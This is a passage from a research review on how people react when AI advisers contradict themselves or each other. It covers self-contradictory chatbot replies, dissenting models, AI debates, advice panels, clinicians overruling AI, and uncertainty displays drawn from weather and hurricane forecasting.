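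The researchers then asked participants to retry the same questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. Participants kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. The sample is too small to prove much, but the results suggest that questioning a chatbot further can reassure users without correcting them.

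In the main experiment, 308 participants each answered eight difficult yes/no or two-choice questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation and with links to sources. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, Theta said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share just under half.

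People agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, about 73% when there was no explanation, and 69.7% when the explanation was contradictory. Because there were only two options, their accuracy in these cases was 16.7% with consistent explanations and 30.3% with contradictory ones. Contradictory explanations therefore made people only slightly less likely to accept a wrong answer than they were with no explanation.

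The contradictions arose by accident, so these results depend on three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers was contradictory, so the experiment could not show whether contradictions also make people reject right answers.

Links to sources gave readers another way to discover a conflict. When an answer had no explanation, adding them reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. This is better than a general loss of trust, and it probably happened because a source can show which answer is right. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link.

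### Contradictions that researchers planted

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, repeated the Theta task with 604 people in August 2025. This time, they made half of the explanations contradictory, for both right and wrong answers. One reply said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then said that diving was completely banned in the area.

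Participants agreed with Theta 85% of the time when its reply was consistent and 62% of the time when it was not. This makes it much less likely that the earlier result came from three unusual questions. However, the main analysis did not test whether contradictions reduced agreement more for wrong answers than for right ones. If the reduction is the same for both, and half of the answers are right, people lose as much from rejecting right answers as they gain from rejecting wrong ones.

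Before the task, three quarters of the participants watched a video of about five minutes. One version presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. The others presented them as tools for particular tasks or as possible companions. The videos made no overall difference to how often people agreed with Theta (74% to 77% across the groups). But contradictions reduced agreement more among people who had seen the machine video, from 87% for consistent replies to 57% for contradictory ones.

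One explanation is that knowing how a model produces text makes people more alert to its mistakes, or more willing to act on them. Lee and colleagues found that some participants misunderstood why Infomigo's passages differed and thought conflicting information had confused it. A short explanation beside two conflicting answers might make the warning more effective, but none of these studies tested that combination.

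### When a second model argues the other side

In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2024) gave readers a second model that disagreed with the first. The task was to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by people who had seen only the hotel's name and website. People working alone get at most about 62% right. The main model was 87% accurate and the second 79%. Both were classifiers, not chatbots. They labeled each review as real or deceptive, and software highlighted the words that had most influenced each prediction.

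The 178 participants each judged the same 20 reviews, chosen from those on which the two models disagreed. The main model was right about 12 of them and wrong about eight. Everyone saw its prediction, and the researchers divided participants into four groups according to what else they saw:

- nothing more
- highlighted words that supported the prediction
- the same supporting words, followed by the second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported it
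- the main model's own evidence both for and against its prediction

People who saw the second model's dissent followed the main model's wrong predictions significantly less often than those who saw only the supporting words. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

If accuracy stayed the same while over-reliance fell, people must also have rejected more correct predictions. For example, if dissent reduced over-reliance on the eight wrong predictions from 60% to 45%, the average person would make 1.2 fewer mistakes on those reviews. They would have to make 1.2 more mistakes on the other 12 for the total score to stay the same.

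A later comparison supports this reading. Reingold and colleagues had 45 people judge the same reviews without AI help, and they were right 61% of the time. Their agreement with the main model was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.34 among people who saw one supporting explanation, but among those who also saw the dissent it was about the same as among people with no AI. The second model seems to have cancelled the first one's influence, so that people relied on their own judgement.

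That did no harm here, because the main model was right on only 60% of the chosen reviews. It could also be a sensible response in ordinary use. The models disagreed on 10% of the test reviews, so a reader could think independently about those and follow the main model on the others. But participants saw dissent on every review, so the experiment did not test whether people would use disagreement selectively.

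### One model arguing both sides

A developer can also produce opposing arguments by asking a single model for both. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-3.5 and 80 online workers. Participants judged whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. The table shows how often participants were right in three of the five groups.

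| What people saw | All claims | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

A fourth group saw two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. This reduced over-reliance on ChatGPT for claims it would have got wrong, but accuracy fell from 87% to 73% on claims it would have got right. Overall, the group did no better than people who read the Wikipedia passages, although the passages took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for a single explanation.

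The arguments for the wrong side were sometimes poor. To dispute the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune, ChatGPT cited proposals for future missions and concluded that more than one had already been there. A careful reader could catch that error. But a model instructed to argue both sides will produce conflicting arguments about every claim, however certain the facts are. The conflict is then not a sign of uncertainty, and readers can judge the claim only by the quality of the arguments.

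Newer models argue better, which could make them more helpful to readers or more misleading. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy defended one of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, such as mirror life or the history of supersonic aircraft. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. People chose one of the statements before and after reading the debate.

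Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% when people saw opposing arguments, a statistically significant gain. When a single copy argued for one statement, which was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Opposing arguments, unlike one-sided advice, therefore seem to have helped people correct mistaken beliefs.

The final score of 57.6% is less impressive than the gain. Guessing would give 50%, and judging by the percentages, the debate group had only about 90 people, too few to show that 57.6% is reliably better than chance. The starting score was low by design, because about half of the participants began with a false belief about the subject. When Carro and colleagues instead tested people on a related question after the debate, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change was not significant.

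Other debate experiments have had mixed results. In their review, Carro and colleagues report that debate worked better than one-sided advice when the debaters could consult a text that the judge could not see. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting judges answer directly. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who read AI debates about COVID-19 claims judged 70.1% of them correctly. Debaters can point readers to useful evidence if they have it, but two chatbots that are both guessing can offer little more than persuasive writing.

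### From one AI to rival chatbots

In most of these experiments, readers understood the conflicting text to come from one AI. Infomigo wrote all the Nobel passages, and Theta contradicted itself. Swoopes and colleagues told participants to imagine that they had asked the same model ten times. Applying the results to someone who compares ChatGPT with Gemini is therefore an inference, and there are reasons to think that person might behave differently.

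An AI that contradicts itself gives readers a reason to doubt it, but when two companies' chatbots disagree, a reader can blame one and go on trusting the other, perhaps because they pay for it or it agrees with them. The disagreement might then do little to reduce over-reliance on the favoured chatbot. Rival chatbots also write in different styles and at different lengths, so their ordinary replies would give readers more irrelevant differences to judge by than the closely matched Nobel passages did. Longer explanations are known to raise confidence without helping people spot errors.

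The hotel-review experiment comes closest to testing the effect of a separate source, because participants were told that "another model" had made the opposite prediction. They relied less on the main model when it was wrong than people who saw that model's own evidence for and against. But the second group never saw an opposite prediction, so the conflicting prediction itself may have caused the difference, rather than its attribution to another model. A direct test would show everyone the same two conflicting answers and tell only half of them that the answers came from different AIs. Existing experiments with separate advisers have mostly used short verdicts, and readers can count those more easily than they can compare paragraphs.

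## Second opinions and panels of AI advisers

Most experiments with separate advisers use questions with two possible answers, which are easy to score and make it clear whether the advisers disagree. The question is whether disagreement makes people follow wrong advice less often without making them reject correct advice more often.

### A second opinion on every case

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments on this question and registered their measures and analyses in advance. Participants decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. An AI model trained for the task predicted the answer for every review and was right on 15. Participants saw the prediction straight away, without first giving their own answer, much as someone consulting a chatbot would.

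In Experiment 1, a control group saw only the AI's predictions. Three other groups also saw a second opinion from another online worker on every review. The researchers had earlier asked 34 workers to judge the reviews without AI help. They picked the three who agreed with the AI most often, three who agreed about half the time and the three who agreed least, and showed each group the opinions of one of these sets. In total, 428 people took part.

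| How often the second opinion agreed with the AI | How often it was right | Fall in over-reliance | Rise in under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 72% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 52% | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 42% | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The last two columns show the difference from the control group in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium. All six differences were statistically significant. People with second opinions followed the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and both effects were largest where the second opinion contradicted the AI most often. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

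In the group whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. But the AI was right on 15 predictions and wrong on only five, so the average person made 0.6 fewer mistakes on the wrong predictions and 0.9 more on the right ones. The same shifts would have reduced total mistakes only if the AI had been right less than about 66% of the time.

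The table's second column shows the accuracy of the second opinions, derived from the rates Lu and colleagues give for how often the workers agreed with the AI's right and wrong predictions. The workers who agreed least were right less than half the time, and their dissent carried almost no information. The AI was right on 75% of the reviews overall and on 74% of those where one of these workers contradicted it. Even when one of the best workers contradicted it, the AI was right 57% of the time, so nobody could have gained by abandoning the AI at every disagreement. To gain anything, participants had to go back to the review and work out who was right.

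They seem not to have done so. When one of the best workers contradicted the AI, the odds that a participant followed it fell by 70% if the AI was right and by 68% if it was wrong. Disagreement from the much less accurate workers had a broadly similar effect. Participants who saw the most disagreement became more confident in their right decisions, but they did not make more right decisions.

One reason may be that few people read the reviews properly. Each review was 280 to 300 words long, and the median participant finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds. Reading every review in that time would mean reading about 1,900 words a minute, so most participants must have skimmed. Someone who has skimmed a review has little basis for choosing between two verdicts on it. Non-experts are in a similar position, but these participants could have settled the matter by reading more of the review.

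Experiment 2 tested whether the stated source of a second opinion matters. Lu and colleagues gave 516 new participants the same reviews and drew second opinions from the workers who had agreed with the AI most and least. They told some participants that these opinions came from another worker, and others that they came from another AI model trained with a different algorithm. The stated source made no significant difference to over-reliance, under-reliance or accuracy.

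All four groups with second opinions under-relied on the AI more than the control group did, and three of them over-relied on it less. Two of the four were significantly less accurate than the control group. Those drops may be due to chance, because the tests treated each person's 20 decisions as if 20 different people had made them, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. There was no sign that second opinions improved accuracy.

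The lack of a label effect makes it more reasonable to apply results about human second opinions to AI ones. However, workers wrote every second opinion in the experiment, so it did not test a real second model. A real one would probably share more of the first model's errors than the workers did and contradict it less often.

### Second opinions on request

Many of the harmful disagreements occurred when the AI was right. If people have some sense of when the AI is wrong, they might do better if they can choose when to see a second opinion. In Experiment 3, Lu and colleagues gave some of their 336 participants a button that revealed another worker's judgement.

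Only about a third of the people with the button ever used it. Across everyone who had it, under-reliance was again significantly higher than in the control group, while over-reliance and accuracy did not differ significantly.

The results looked better among people who had asked for a second opinion at least once. Lu and colleagues matched 31 people who had requested opinions from the workers who usually agreed with the AI to 31 people in the control group by age, education and other traits. Over-reliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matches, and under-reliance was not significantly higher. Accuracy was 73% among those who asked and 69% among their matches, a difference that could be due to chance. But among the 44 people who requested opinions from the workers who seldom agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell and under-reliance rose, as in the earlier experiments.

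This is the most hopeful result in the study, but it is weak. Lu and colleagues suggest that second opinions helped partly because people tended to ask for them when the AI was wrong, but the tendency was slight. Those 31 people asked on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. People who choose to ask may also be more careful or more sceptical than people who don't, and matching on age and education would not remove that difference.

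In the group whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, under-reliance rose significantly overall, but not among the people who asked for a second opinion. Much of the rise must have come from people who never pressed the button and so saw the same advice as the control group. Seeing the button may have made them suspect that the AI was unreliable, or the groups may have differed by chance.

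### Panels of three and five

When a larger panel disagrees, the user can still follow the majority. Tsuchiya and Baba tested panels of one, three and five AI advisers with 260 people in Japan. They used the income task and two others, in which participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Each participant did one task of 50 cases, with the same panel size throughout.

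The advisers were decision trees, simple models that make predictions by applying a series of tests to the facts in a profile. Each tree was right on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of each prediction, based on the three facts that influenced it most. Participants went through the advisers one at a time and had to identify the facts each one relied on, so they could not simply count votes.

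Accuracy was higher with three advisers than with one on two of the tasks, rising from 70.6% to 73.7% on income and from a median of about 64% to about 68% on dating. The size of the panel made no significant difference on reoffending. Panels of five were not significantly better than a single adviser on any task.

These gains are modest compared with what people could have achieved by copying one adviser throughout. Doing so would have earned them a score of 70%, more than the typical participant scored on dating even with three advisers.

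To see how people responded to disagreement, Tsuchiya and Baba separated cases where a panel of three was unanimous from cases where it split 2 to 1. The table covers only cases where the person's first answer differed from the panel's majority.

| Task | Vote | Followed a right majority | Followed a wrong majority | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 to 0 | 90% | 79% | 57% |
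| Income | 2 to 1 | 46% | 40% | 51% |
| Reoffending | 3 to 0 | 54% | 58% | 53% |
| Reoffending | 2 to 1 | 31% | 25% | 47% |
| Dating | 3 to 0 | 59% | 68% | 57% |
| Dating | 2 to 1 | 37% | 35% | 48% |

On the income task, people kept a right answer against a unanimous but wrong panel only 21% of the time. When one adviser dissented, they kept it 60% of the time. But dissent also made them accept right advice less often, 46% of the time instead of 90%, so the first result alone doesn't show that their judgement improved.

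If disagreement made people more discerning, the gap between how often they follow right and wrong majorities should widen when the panel splits. On the income task, it shrank from 11 percentage points to 6. On the other two tasks, people followed wrong unanimous panels slightly more often than right ones, but when the panel split, they followed right majorities slightly more often than wrong ones. These differences are small. They are also uncertain, because unanimous panels seldom contradicted a participant's right answer and some averages use only a few cases per person. Splits had a far larger effect on how often people followed the majority, right or wrong, which fell by 22 to 44 points in all three tasks.

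The last column gives the share of these cases that people got right in the end. For income, the paper's table marks the difference between 57% and 51% as statistically significant, but its text reports no significant difference on any task. The discrepancy does not affect the case for disagreement as an aid to judgement, because people did better after unanimous advice than after split advice.

Panels of five let people see how lopsided a disagreement was. Averaged over the three tasks, people who had disagreed with the majority came round to it as follows:

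| Vote | Followed a right majority | Followed a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 77% | 59% |
| 4 to 1 | 53% | 46% |
| 3 to 2 | 26% | 27% |

Final answers were significantly more accurate than first answers on all three tasks when the panel split 4 to 1, but on none of them when it split 3 to 2.

Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, and some participants did say that disagreement confused them. A simpler explanation is that a 3 to 2 majority is weak evidence. By the vote-margin rule, it counts for no more than one adviser's opinion, so people who had already formed their own were reasonable to give it little weight.

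Tsuchiya and Baba also argue that dissent improved accuracy by encouraging people to rely on themselves, but this cannot fully explain the improvement. Someone who keeps their first answer is as accurate as before, so any gain between the first and final answers must come from switching to the majority. Dissent can prevent some harmful switches, but here it also prevented helpful ones.

### Why splits and hard cases go together

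The researchers drew trees at random and recorded their votes, without controlling when the panels would split, so panels tended to split on hard cases. On income and dating, participants were less confident in their first answers, given before they saw any advice, on the cases that later split a panel of three. People may therefore have behaved differently after a split partly because the case was unclear, and not only because an adviser dissented.

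Changes in confidence are less open to this objection, because they compare the same person on the same case before and after the advice. On a scale from 0 to 6, confidence rose by 0.4 to 0.5 points after unanimous advice from three advisers and fell by about 0.2 after a 2 to 1 split. With five advisers, confidence stayed about the same after a 4 to 1 vote, but a 3 to 2 vote lowered it by 0.6 points on income and 0.4 on reoffending. People evidently did notice how the advisers split, and adjusted their confidence in the right direction.

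This suggests how a panel can help people who are no better at judging advice. If unanimous panels are right more often than divided ones, someone who follows unanimous panels and hesitates over divided ones will follow good advice more often, without having to work out which advisers are mistaken. But the benefit depends on agreement being a sign of accuracy, which it may not be if the advisers share errors. The trees had all learned from the same 500 cases, and the averages in the paper imply that panels of three were unanimous on between half and two thirds of cases, compared with 37% for independent advisers of the same accuracy.

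### Agreement that carries no information

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, removed the link between agreement and accuracy. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 assessed each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the written specifications and once from both. Three car experts decided the right answers without seeing the AI's verdicts.

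The overall verdict came from the assessment that used both sources. Some participants saw only that verdict, while others also saw the two partial ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether the two partial verdicts agreed or conflicted, so agreement did not make the overall verdict more likely to be right.

| Partial verdicts | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
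|---|---|---|
| Agreed, hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed, shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Conflicted, hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Conflicted, shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Seeing the partial verdicts agree made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Seeing them conflict changed nothing.

This seems to contradict Lu and colleagues, who found that agreement did not raise reliance and disagreement lowered it. The vote counts may explain the difference. In the film-review task, a disagreement left the AI and the second opinion tied at one vote each. With the cars, the overall verdict always matched one of the two partial verdicts, so people who saw a conflict in effect saw a 2 to 1 vote in the AI's favour.

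Tsuchiya and Baba's results fit that reading. With a single adviser, the switch fraction was 0.54 on income, 0.33 on reoffending and 0.43 on dating. Unanimous panels of three raised it by 0.20 to 0.30, while 2 to 1 splits lowered it by only 0.05 to 0.10. Some of this gap reflects the difference between easy and hard cases, but the results suggest that panels influence people more by reassuring them when the advisers agree than by warning them when they don't.

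The participants who ignored the conflict in the car experiment were right to do so, because the researchers had made it meaningless. The mistake was to treat agreement as proof, particularly when both partial verdicts came from the same model. Mishra and colleagues therefore suggest showing the partial verdicts only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict implies about the AI's reliability. Neither idea has been tested. Participants also never learned whether their answers were right, so they couldn't find out how far to trust agreement. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people learned how reliable a language model was over a series of conversations only if they were told the truth afterwards, which most people who compare chatbots are not.

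Showing the partial verdicts raised overall accuracy by about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Participants in all four conditions averaged between 62% and 67%, and would have scored 75% by always following the AI.

An experiment in which rival language models give conflicting verdicts would be closer to ordinary use, but the nearest evidence still comes from single systems. In the Theta experiment, for instance, Chen and colleagues found that self-contradictory replies lowered people's confidence in their answers but had no reliable effect on their accuracy.

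### Pressure from a group of AIs

People may follow a unanimous panel because they take agreement as evidence or because they feel pressure to fit in. If they learn that the advisers are copies of one another, people who treat agreement as evidence might discount it, but social pressure could persist.

Tsuchiya and Baba's participants mostly described agreement among the AIs as evidence. One wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". Others mentioned pressure, but average ratings of how pushy the AIs seemed ranged from 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. People who felt more pressure did not generally switch more often. The relationship was significant in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size, the reoffending task with five advisers.

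Tsuchiya and Baba also tried to increase the social pressure by giving the advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone. They tested panels of three such advisers with another 88 people, and neither accuracy nor reliance changed significantly on any task.

On matters of opinion, pressure seems to play a larger part. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss social issues, such as whether to allow self-driving cars on public roads, with one, three or five AI agents that all took the same side. Participants opposed by three agents moved towards the agents' position by an average of 0.51 points on a six-point scale, while those opposed by one agent moved away by an average of 0.16 points. Five agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one, and some people facing five moved further from the agents' position.

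The share of participants who reported feeling pressure rose from 3% with one agent to 12% with three and 20% with five. But participants did not find the arguments more accurate when more agents made them. Song and colleagues suggest that people regard several AIs as one system repeating itself. That would be sensible for agents running on the same model but not for independent ones.

The two studies probably got different results because they asked different kinds of questions. Opinions on self-driving cars have no correct answer, so people have less reason to treat a majority as evidence. Someone guessing a stranger's income has little other evidence to use. Studies with robots have also produced mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites one study in which children conformed to a group of robots and adults tended to resist, and another in which people did conform.

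Pressure may be harder to notice when AI agents join a group of people instead of advising one person. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), the pull towards the group's shared wording grew with the proportion of AI agents. The researchers attribute the consensus more to people conforming to expressions that had become common in the group than to persuasion. A participant might mistake the agreement for several independent judgements when the agents had produced much of it.

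### Clinicians whose diagnosis differs from an AI's

Doctors can draw on knowledge that online volunteers lack when they face a disagreement. Most research on them has compared one clinician's judgement with one AI's, so it shows how experts respond when an AI contradicts them, but not when two AIs contradict each other.

Expertise appears to help when a person and an AI disagree. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images, saw an AI's diagnosis and then gave a final one. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these cases and were right in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33.

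These counts imply that the clinicians accepted at least 84% of the AI's right diagnoses and at most 33% of its wrong ones. The gap was always much smaller among Tsuchiya and Baba's participants. The clinicians could look at the image again with the AI's suggestion in mind, and they knew enough to recognise a disease once prompted to consider it. Their rejections were still wrong more often than right. Professors of ear medicine were right in 11 of the 26 cases where they overruled the AI.

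Clinicians also sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis that matched the AI's. After seeing the AI's diagnosis, they changed 46 right diagnoses to wrong ones, and in 33 of those cases their first diagnosis had been the same as the AI's.

Bad advice can mislead experts too. In *Do as AI say*, physicians received chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes inaccurate. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when it had the AI label, but inaccurate advice made physicians' diagnoses significantly worse under either label, in line with the small effect of labels in the film-review experiment.

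The order in which a doctor and an AI give their opinions may matter too. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial, compared clinicians who saw an AI's opinion before working on a case with others who saw it afterwards. Those who saw it first scored 85% and those who saw it afterwards scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. Clinicians with only conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by about nine percentage points. The trial did not establish why, but people who have already committed to an answer may be slower to accept a correction.

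Some clinicians already use AI much as Lu and colleagues' participants used the request button. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study on detecting skin cancer, experienced clinicians said they turned to an AI when they were still unsure after making their own assessment. They differed on whether its opinion was like that of a more expert colleague, a peer or a less expert colleague, which would affect how much weight a disagreement with the AI deserved.

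Clinicians can also respond to disagreement by collecting more evidence, which most experiments don't allow. The volunteers who judged film reviews and incomes, for example, had to choose between the verdicts in front of them. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* asked heart specialists what they would do if an AI contradicted them about coronary artery disease. The most common answer was to order further investigations, and many would consult a colleague or review the patient's records. These are only stated intentions, but they describe a better use of disagreement than picking a side.

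Asking another person works best if that person makes up their own mind. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared two ways of combining human and AI judgements across ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. In one, a person saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. In the other, a person and the AI answered separately, and a second person broke the tie if they differed. People who saw the advice rejected 80% of the wrong advice that opposed their first answer, but they also seldom changed their minds when the advice was right. The independent tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, but they were more accurate overall because they usually sided with the AI when it was right, and it was right far more often than not.

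## Showing the spread as a score, a phrase or a picture

A tool that puts a question to several models can condense their answers into a percentage, a range, a cautious phrase or a plot instead of showing the user every answer. Each of these is quicker to read than the full answers but leaves something out.

Suppose a user asks five chatbots when a certain bridge opened. Three answer 1931 and two answer 1958. The tool could display this panel in four ways:

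| Format | What the user sees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "1931 (60% of models agree)" | The rival answer and how far off it is |
| Range | "Between 1931 and 1958" | The votes, and the fact that no model gave a year in between |
| Phrase | "I'm not sure, but it seems to have opened in 1931" | The votes, the rival answer and the size of the doubt |
| Plot | Three dots at 1931 and two at 1958 on a line of years | The models' reasons and sources |

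The percentage is the share of models that gave the answer, but it is easily misread as the chance that the answer is right. A range suits quantities such as prices better than dates. An average would be even worse here, because it would come to about 1942, a year no model gave. The phrase would fit a 4 to 1 split just as well as this one.

Only the plot shows that the answers form two separate clusters. A user who sees them might suspect that the bridge opened twice, to trains in 1931 and to cars in 1958. In that case both answers are right, and the user needs to ask a clearer question.

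### Decisions with and without a probability

Weather forecasters have faced this choice for much longer than chatbot developers. They run one model many times from slightly different starting conditions, or run several models, and call the variation among the predictions the ensemble spread. Not everyone wants to see the spread, and LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, quotes a general in the US Army Corps of Engineers who told atmospheric scientists, "We need less data and more decision-level information."

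Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, tested whether the public can use a probability. The details come from LeClerc's dissertation. Students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads ice-free. On each of 120 winter days, they saw a forecast of the overnight low and could spend $1,000 on salt. If they didn't salt the roads and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $6,000 penalty. Salting therefore saves money in the long run whenever the chance of freezing is above one in six, or about 17%.

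One group saw only the forecast temperature. A second also saw the probability of freezing, and a third saw the same figure as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". The fourth got a computer aid's recommendation on whether to salt, based on the 17% rule.

The probability matters because the same temperature forecast can come with different chances of freezing. If the forecast is 35°F and the chance of freezing is 20%, doubling the spread of possible temperatures raises that chance to about 34%. LeClerc doubled the spread for half of the days, so the forecasts for those days missed by 6.5°F on average instead of 3.3°F.

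The next table covers the roughly 150 people who got the more accurate forecasts first. The shortfall is how much worse their average decision was than the best possible one, given the true probabilities.

| Forecast | Shortfall per decision | Trust in the forecast (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.1 |
| With a recommendation | $293 | 2.2 |
| With a probability | $223 | 2.6 |
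| With a frequency | $205 | 2.8 |

Anyone who always followed the recommendation would have had no shortfall, but people who were given it did not do significantly better than people who were given only the temperature. They often ignored the recommendation, perhaps because it came with no explanation of how the aid had weighed the costs.

People who saw a probability or frequency were also better at judging when to salt. On the days with more accurate forecasts, they salted 77% of the time when it was worthwhile, compared with 70% in the other two groups, and 16% of the time when it was not, compared with 26%. A display that only made people more cautious would have raised both rates.

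They still took too many risks when the probability was low. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, people who saw the probability failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% of those who saw only the temperature. The few who described a cut-off for salting put it at 31% on average, nearly twice the best value. They could read the number but did not know how high it had to be before they should salt. Similarly, a chatbot user who sees "60% of models agree" does not know whether that is enough agreement to act on.

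The benefit also disappeared among people who got the less accurate forecasts first. They made about equally good decisions whichever forecast they saw, and their trust stayed lower even after the forecasts improved. Early bad experiences seem to make people discount a useful number.

Conditions in this experiment were otherwise very favourable, because the probabilities were reliable and participants learned the actual temperature after each decision. The participants were students, but Joslyn (2021) reports in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* that the benefits of numeric estimates do not depend on higher education.

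### Hurricane cones and tracks

The US National Hurricane Center publishes a "cone of uncertainty" for each storm. Forecasters draw it from the record of past forecasts, so that the storm's centre should stay inside about two thirds of the time. The cone widens because the path is harder to predict further ahead. Forecasters can instead plot a sample of possible tracks as separate lines.

In *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) showed students in Utah either the cone or the tracks, with an oil rig marked on the map. The students judged how large or how intense the storm would be if it reached the rig. When the rig was at the centre of the forecast path, those who saw the cone expected a larger and stronger storm than those who saw the tracks. Afterwards, 70% of the cone group said the display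 showed the hurricane growing, compared with 39% of the track group, although neither display contains information about the storm's size.

The tracks were clearer, but still only 53% of people who saw them said the display showed forecasters becoming less certain over time, compared with 39% for the cone.

People misread tracks too, by treating each line as a prediction in its own right. The lines are a sample of possible paths, so a place between two of them is not safe. In a second experiment, 43 students saw two rigs about 100 km apart and chose the one they thought would suffer more damage. The rig nearer the centre of the forecast was always the better choice, but students chose the farther rig in 304 of 688 trials when one of the plotted lines happened to run through it. When the line ran through the nearer rig instead, they chose the farther one in only 12 of 688.

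Readers could make both mistakes with the bridge panel. They could take "between 1931 and 1958" to mean that construction lasted 27 years, much as people took the width of the cone for the size of the storm. If they see the dots, they may focus on the one that matches what they already believed.

### Scores on a chatbot's answer

A chatbot's answer usually contains several claims, and a tool can attach a score to the whole answer or to its parts. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways of doing this with 192 people in the United States, none of whom worked in medicine. Each person answered eight hard yes/no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which got four of them right. They could follow the links in its answers or search Google before deciding.

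All participants read the same answers, but the researchers computed the uncertainty scores differently for each group:

- For the whole answer (output level), they asked the model to state a number from 0% to 100%, which appeared as a bar.
- For each step of the reasoning (relation level), the model divided its answer into a central claim and arguments for and against it, and stated a number for each. Software adjusted these numbers and displayed them in a diagram.
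- For each word (token level), they used the probabilities with which the model had generated the text, and shaded the less probable words red.

If a word consists of m tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, its uncertainty is

U = 1 − exp((1/m) Σⱼ log pⱼ)

A word made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, gets a score of 40%.

None of these scores comes from comparing several outputs. The first two are the model's reports about itself, which *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns may reflect learned rhetoric rather than internal uncertainty. The word scores reflect how easily the model could have written a different word at that point, but that word may be a synonym. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to uncertainty displays, and only indirectly how they would respond to a panel's spread.

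| Score shown | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final answers right | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Marking individual words significantly increased how often people agreed with the AI, from 67% to 73% overall, and agreement rose for both right and wrong answers. One likely reason is that most words in a fluent answer are easy to predict, so most of the text stays unshaded and looks reliable even when the conclusion is false.

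The other two scores did not significantly change agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. This drop would have been an improvement if it had occurred mainly on wrong answers, but Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant evidence that any display made confidence track the AI's correctness more closely. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups either.

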